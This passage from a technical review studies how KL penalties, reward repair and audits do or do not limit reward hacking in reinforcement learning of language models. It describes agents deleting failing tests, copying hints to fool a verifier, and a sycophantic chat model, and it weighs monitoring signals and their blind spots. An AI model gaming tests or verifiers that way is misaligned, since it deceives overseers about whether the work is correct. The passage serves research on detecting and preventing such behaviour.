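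They also tried rewarding agents for moving away from a policy known to exploit the proxy, with no limit on their distance from the reference. In the traffic task, this gave a score of −1.07, slightly better than the best result from penalizing distance from the reference. In the glucose simulator, rewarding agents for choosing different actions from the exploiting policy gave −10.4, about a quarter as negative as the score from training on the true reward.

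The glucose result is probably an artefact. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the same simulator and explain that all rewards are zero once the patient dies. Because the true reward consists of penalties for health risk, an agent that kills the patient early could score better than one that keeps the patient alive, unless death carries a large penalty. The median score also stayed between −10.3 and −10.6 at ten strengths that differed by a factor of up to 1,000, as it would if the agent was always overdosing the patient. Neither group tested this explanation, but a simulator's "true" reward can have errors too.

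### When the reference is weak

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that a poor reference limits what any closeness penalty can achieve. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference's poor behaviour, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. If no intermediate strength works well, the designer has to fix the proxy.

Preference-Based Reward Repair adds a learned correction to the proxy reward. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward with no penalty for moving away from the reference. It then compares the policy's runs with the reference's runs and fits the correction to the resulting preferences. Two extra terms in the loss keep the correction small on pairs of runs that the proxy already ranks correctly, and on the better run in pairs that it ranks wrongly. The correction therefore works mainly by lowering the reward for the worse run.

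They tested it in the same four simulators, with preferences generated from the true reward. Each round used 361 comparisons in traffic and in the grid world, 1,521 in glucose and 6,241 in pandemic. Some reference policies were weaker than those Laidlaw and colleagues used. The glucose and traffic references imitated only a few demonstrations, and the grid world reference had learned on a layout with fewer tomatoes.

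The repaired rewards produced policies better than the reference in all four environments. After two rounds, these policies did much better than every rival method except in traffic, where a method that learned a reward from scratch did equally well. One rival kept the original proxy and penalised distance from the reference in occupancy, using the true reward to choose the type and strength of the penalty. It still did worse than the repaired rewards, so on these tasks a better proxy helped more than a well-tuned limit on distance.

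The results only partly support the argument about weak references. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried replacing the reference each round with the latest policy in two rival methods that learn from preferences. This should have helped if staying close to a poor reference were the main obstacle, but they found no substantial improvement. Their own method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference, which suggests that a reference can be useful for comparison without being good. But in the grid world, the method could not reach near-optimal performance when the proxy was a random network.

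The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues helps explain what "weak" should mean. A reference can score badly and still visit the states that a better policy needs, in which case the theorem may guarantee an improvement. Their grid-world reference took random actions 10% of the time, which lowered its reward but widened the range of states it visited. A reference that never goes near half of the tomatoes has a more serious weakness, because any policy that waters those tomatoes is infinitely far from it.

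The repaired rewards were not safe at every distance from the reference policy either. In the glucose simulator, a policy eventually got worse when it was trained on a repaired reward for much longer than policies were trained during the repair.

### Does a KL penalty limit plans or only style?

Some people who train language models suspect that a KL penalty mainly keeps the text sounding natural and does little to limit what the model is trying to do. If so, a penalised model could write fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating.

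Over a long task, a KL penalty can be larger for small changes of wording than for cheating. Suppose a software agent writes 20,000 tokens while fixing a bug, and small changes of wording add up to 400 nats, as they can in long reasoning. Suppose also that the reference deletes the failing tests, instead of fixing the code, in one task out of 1,000. A policy that always deletes them adds only about 6.9 nats, because after the deletion it can continue much as the reference would. If success earns a reward of 1 and β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.001, the penalty is 0.4 for the changes of wording and about 0.007 for the cheating.

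KL divergence limits an agent's plans because each plan has some probability under the reference. With a budget of 1 nat for the whole task, the agent could delete the tests at most 22% of the time, the same limit as for the hard mathematics problem. But the agent's wording could then barely differ from the reference's. The penalty depends on how unusual a plan is under the reference, not on how much harm it does, and over a long transcript most of it comes from differences in style.

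Two earlier cases fit this pattern. In the sign-flip accident described by Ziegler and colleagues, the text stayed fluent while its content became as bad as possible. The silent teacher described by Cohen and colleagues is closer to an agent because it acted over many turns. A KL budget did not stop it from adopting a useless strategy.

There is little direct evidence on language agents that use tools. The 2026 recipes for software agents that Lambert lists leave out the KL penalty, so we can't tell from those agents what it would have prevented. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model only on single responses, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied agents that did not use language. A direct test would train one tool-using agent at several penalty strengths and count how often it cheats. For now, the suspicion seems right about the small penalties in common use but wrong as a claim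 about KL divergence in general.

A penalty on occupancy might suit such agents better, depending on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, occupancy is no improvement, because a reworded message is still a different state. If the state is the condition of the files, accounts and messages the agent leaves behind, rewording its reasoning adds nothing to the divergence, while deleting the tests in every task still adds 6.9 nats. In the simulators, the discriminator that takes only states as input already works this way. For a software agent, it would need many runs of the reference on similar tasks, and someone would have to decide which changes to the outside world to include in its input.

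## How can one tell whether a distant policy is safe?

KL divergence does not measure whether a change was good, so a developer with a distant policy needs other evidence. The training record is the easiest to obtain. But when a verifier accepts some wrong answers, the developer cannot tell from that record whether the policy is giving them, so someone has to check at least some outputs against a better standard.

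### Two programs that pass the same tests

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training with a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Training raises the share of accepted answers, which counts right and wrong ones alike. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same score.

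Suppose exactly two programs pass all the tests for a coding task. Given an empty list, program A returns zero and program B stops with an error, but none of the tests uses an empty list. The user may want zero, may want an error, or may not care. The training record, which contains the prompts, the programs, the test results, the policy's probabilities and every update, is identical in all three cases because the user's wishes never enter the training.

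An alarm for accepted errors therefore goes off equally often whether the user doesn't care, so there are no errors, or wants zero, so every copy of B is an error. Even given that one program is wrong, a monitor can't identify which one. Picking B is correct if the user wants zero and incorrect if the user wants an error. Likewise, a change to training that makes B rarer removes errors for the first user and correct answers for the second. Moya and colleagues prove these results in general by comparing two worlds in which the right and wrong accepted answers swap places. A longer record from the same verifier does not help tell the two worlds apart.

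The record's only information about correctness comes from the verifier. A monitor with more information, such as a person who reads both programs and knows what the user wants, may still work. The result is most useful for testing proposed warning signs, because a sign that depends only on the policy and the verifier's scores can't be guaranteed to separate correct answers from accepted errors.

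### Why a KL penalty doesn't help

A KL penalty depends only on the policy and its reference, so it can't show whether a distant policy is safe. Suppose the reference writes program A, which returns zero, 60% of the time and program B, which raises an error, 40% of the time. If both earn the same reward, the penalty pulls every policy back towards 60/40. Consider a policy that has moved to 90/10, which is 0.23 nats away. Returning it all the way to 60/40 lowers its success rate from 90% to 60% if the user wants zero, but raises it from 10% to 40% if the user wants an error.

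Moya and colleagues note that the penalty limits the damage, because the ceiling on changes in reward also applies to accepted errors. A policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can make these errors at most 10 percentage points more common, but the same limit applies to any increase in correct answers.

Even a policy that optimises the penalised objective exactly keeps the reference's proportion of right to wrong answers among the accepted answers to a prompt. It multiplies the reference's probability of each of them by the same factor, whether the answer is right or wrong. If 56% of the reference's accepted answers to a prompt are wrong, so are 56% of the optimal policy's, at any strength of penalty.

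### Correcting the training with audits

Moya and colleagues use audits to find out whether accepted answers are really correct. The developer audits each accepted answer with a known probability, say one in four, and counts each error found four times to make up for the answers not checked. This gives an estimate of the direction that would make the policy produce more accepted errors. The method removes the part of that direction that would change the overall acceptance rate and subtracts the rest from the ordinary update. Accepted answers are either correct or errors, so any probability that the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers.

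They prove that errors become rarer if the audits cover every kind of accepted error the policy makes and the correction is stronger than the verifier's pull towards errors. They tested the method on a half-billion-parameter language model. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing digits with pairs of digits, and the model had to convert six digits into twelve. The verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere, so copying it earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. The table gives average results on test prompts after 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty.

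| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with a quarter of them audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The acceptance rate is almost the same for the ruined policy and the good ones. The success rates imply that the policy trained with GRPO alone is at least about 0.8 nats from the starting model, and the fully audited policy at least about 1.0 nats. A KL limit strict enough to rule out every policy with GRPO's error rate would therefore have ruled out the good, audited policy too.

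Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took only 72 audits per run on average. The audits seem to matter more than the step that preserves the acceptance rate. Without that step, the fully audited model still ended at 98.4% correct, but it learned more slowly, reaching 65.6% after five rounds compared with 85.0% with the step.

This was an easy case for auditing. Nearly all the errors came from copying the hint, the labels were exact, and 39% of answers were accepted errors from the start, so even 72 audits would have found many. That many audits would probably have missed an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Every run had a KL coefficient of zero, so the experiment doesn't show how a KL penalty would have compared.

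### Comparing the warning signs

Developers have several other signals to choose from. They differ mainly in what information about correctness they contain.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Broken runs, and policies too close to have changed much | Whether a change is good |
| Proxy reward above a threshold | Scores higher than genuine answers get | Errors with ordinary scores |
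| Disagreement between reward models | Answers that the preference data leave uncertain | Errors that all the models share |
| Unsupported tokens | Answers unlike the reward model's training data | Errors on familiar kinds of answer |
| Fresh evaluation | Failures that the evaluation tests for | Rare failures, and qualities nobody tests |

KL is most informative when the reference behaves well and cheating takes the policy somewhere unusual, as in the simulators of Laidlaw and colleagues. In the gold reward experiments, however, the KL at which true reward peaked depended on the method and the reward model. Lambert shows a healthy GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model, trained without a KL penalty, where reward climbs while KL rises and then fluctuates. A rising KL curve alone is therefore not a reason to stop a run.

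Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a threshold on proxy reward in 2023. A threshold would catch gibberish that a reward model scores far above GPT-5's answers, but it works much less well when the errors are moderate. In the earlier table of light-tailed errors, the policy with a proxy gain of 28 was worse than the reference, while one with a gain of 40 was much better. Finding the right threshold also requires measuring true reward, and a new reward model will probably need a new threshold. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a ceiling on proxy reward did worse than the support rule. With a pass/fail verifier, a threshold is useless because a correct answer and an accepted error both score 1.

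A second reward model can help check the score from the first. Moya and colleagues cite two 2024 papers on combining reward models. Coste and colleagues found that this mitigates overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it does not eliminate it. Anthropic used a related check, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 9*. It split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored the policy with both. A gap between the scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data, but not a bias that both halves share, such as labellers' fondness for long answers.

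Counting unsupported tokens, which are very unlikely under the reward model's training data, helps identify where the reward model's scores are probably unreliable. But even on answers with no unsupported tokens, the rankings from Dai and colleagues' proxy differed from the gold model's in about a quarter of comparisons. The count also can't be used for a verifier that learned from no data.

Of these signals, only fresh evaluation against the true objective adds new information about correctness, but it can still measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its chat model GPT-4o that praised almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the other rewards in training. Offline tests looked good, and users in a live comparison preferred the new model. Expert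 testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The live comparison and the faulty reward both measured what users liked, so the comparison was likely to miss the problem.

### What 300 clean outputs rule out

Suppose a developer draws 300 outputs at random from a distant policy, checks each one carefully and finds no failures. If the policy failed at a rate r, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If n outputs show no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

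This would probably be enough to catch the earlier policy that gave a disastrous response 1% of the time, because a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of missing it. If the policy gave that response 0.1% of the time, the audit would miss it 74% of the time, and the policy's KL divergence from its reference would be only 0.006 nats, too small to raise concern. Keeping the chance of a miss at 5% takes about 30,000 outputs for a rate of one in 10,000, and about 3 million for a rate of one in a million.

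The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every failure and that the sample resembles real use. A checker who notices half the failures can rule out only rates above about 2%. If 1% of requests concern drug doses, a sample of 300 will contain about three, and three clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on that topic.

KL can make audits more efficient but can't replace them. Suppose the developer draws 30,000 outputs from the policy that is disastrous 0.1% of the time, has a program compute ln(π/π0) for each, and reads only the 300 with the highest values. About 30 of the outputs will be disasters, each 1,000 times as likely as under the reference. If the policy has otherwise hardly changed, nearly all the disasters will be among the 300. This works less well on long responses, where wording changes can add hundreds of nats and hide the disaster, so the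 developer still needs to check some ordinary outputs too. Moya and colleagues note that audits that select answers with unequal probabilities still give an unbiased estimate if every accepted answer has a known, positive chance of selection, although rarely selected answers make the estimate noisy.

### Skills that the score does not test

A policy can do well in every audit of its training task and still have lost other skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that KL divergence predicts this loss quite well. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, either by supervised training on given answers or by GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The supervised models had forgotten much more than GRPO models that performed equally well on the new task.

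Forgetting correlated with KL(π0‖π), measured on the new task's prompts, regardless of the training method. A quadratic in this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image classifier, which the researchers could train until it stopped improving, it explained 96%, compared with 93% for KL(π‖π0), 80% for total variation distance, and at most 58% for changes in the network's weights or internal activations. The researchers also constructed labels for the image task that allowed perfect accuracy at the smallest possible KL. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the link between KL and forgetting does not merely reflect the choice of method.

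KL predicts lost skills better than it predicts lost reward. In the gold reward experiments, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning followed different curves when plotted against KL. In the image task, the forgetting curves for supervised training and reinforcement learning coincided. The likely reason is that forgetting means losing abilities the reference had, which distance from the reference measures fairly directly, while true reward on the trained task can rise or fall with distance.

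Other evidence linking KL to forgetting is weaker. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the comparison with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on the other, though each estimate came from only six runs. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that the link did not always hold.

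A KL measured on the new task's prompts doesn't guarantee anything about performance on old ones. The ceiling on changes in reward also applies to scores on other tasks, as *TMS* (2026) shows, but only if the KL is measured on those tasks' prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the penalty in algorithms such as GRPO covers only the current task. A developer who worries about medical advice while training on mathematics should therefore measure KL on medical prompts. If the KL is 0.005 nats on each of them, the average score can't fall by more than 5 points out of 100.

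A KL penalty also seems to matter more for some kinds of training than others. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an arithmetic game. Supervised training on another model's answers raised its accuracy on the game by 25.5 points but lowered its accuracy on other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy on the game by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks, and removing its KL penalty made little difference in most of their experiments. They attribute GRPO's robustness to training on the policy's own outputs, because supervised training on the model's own answers, regenerated at the start of each epoch, also caused little forgetting.

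*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that a KL penalty sharply reduced forgetting in supervised training. Without the penalty, a 14-billion-parameter model had weaker general abilities after training than a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The penalty may be needed mainly when training pushes a model towards text it would not have written, which would be consistent with these results.

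A policy can lose safety behaviour as it moves away from its reference. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores both fell as later fine-tuning moved a model further from its starting point. Most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token, which can still add up to 300 nats over a 1,000-token response.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

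A verifier that checks only final answers does not reward readable reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that training with such a verifier allows a policy's language to drift arbitrarily far from human language, while supervised training keeps the drift below a fixed bound. It also proves that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a policy can reach.

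The second theorem is weaker than it may sound. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the KL divergence from human text to the policy, which becomes infinite if the policy never gives an answer that people sometimes give. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A policy that is right 99% of the time need only be 0.14 nats from them, one that is wrong once in a million tries must be at least 1.06 nats away, and a perfect one is infinitely far away. Most of the drift comes from the last fraction of a percent of accuracy, and none of it requires the reasoning to change. Sullivan and Koller reply that if people usually fail a task, a policy that follows their mistaken reasoning to correct answers has changed what the reasoning means. That seems right for very hard tasks, but the theorem does not show how much readability would be lost for a useful gain in reward.

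Sullivan and Koller's experiments give more direct evidence. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, by reinforcement learning and, separately, by supervised training. Other small models then tried to guess each policy's final answer from part of its reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised training, even when the two policies were about equally accurate. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, so they conclude that drift arises when a policy has to learn something new.

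Larger models show the same problem. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages and that removing these passages made the results considerably worse. They also cite DeepSeek's report that an early reasoning model switched between English and Chinese, and that penalizing the switching made its reasoning more readable but its results worse.

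None of this shows whether KL from the starting model predicts lost readability. Sullivan and Koller define drift relative to human language and estimate it from how well other models follow the reasoning, so they do not report distances from the starting models. A stock opening phrase adds 9.2 nats of KL without making the reasoning harder to read, and a policy that gives a few ordinary words new meanings might mislead a reader at a much smaller KL. A developer can test readability directly by giving readers the reasoning without the final answer and comparing how often they guess that answer for the new policy and for the reference. The readers should not all be models from similar training runs. For Llama and Gemma, policies that differed only in their random seed had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.
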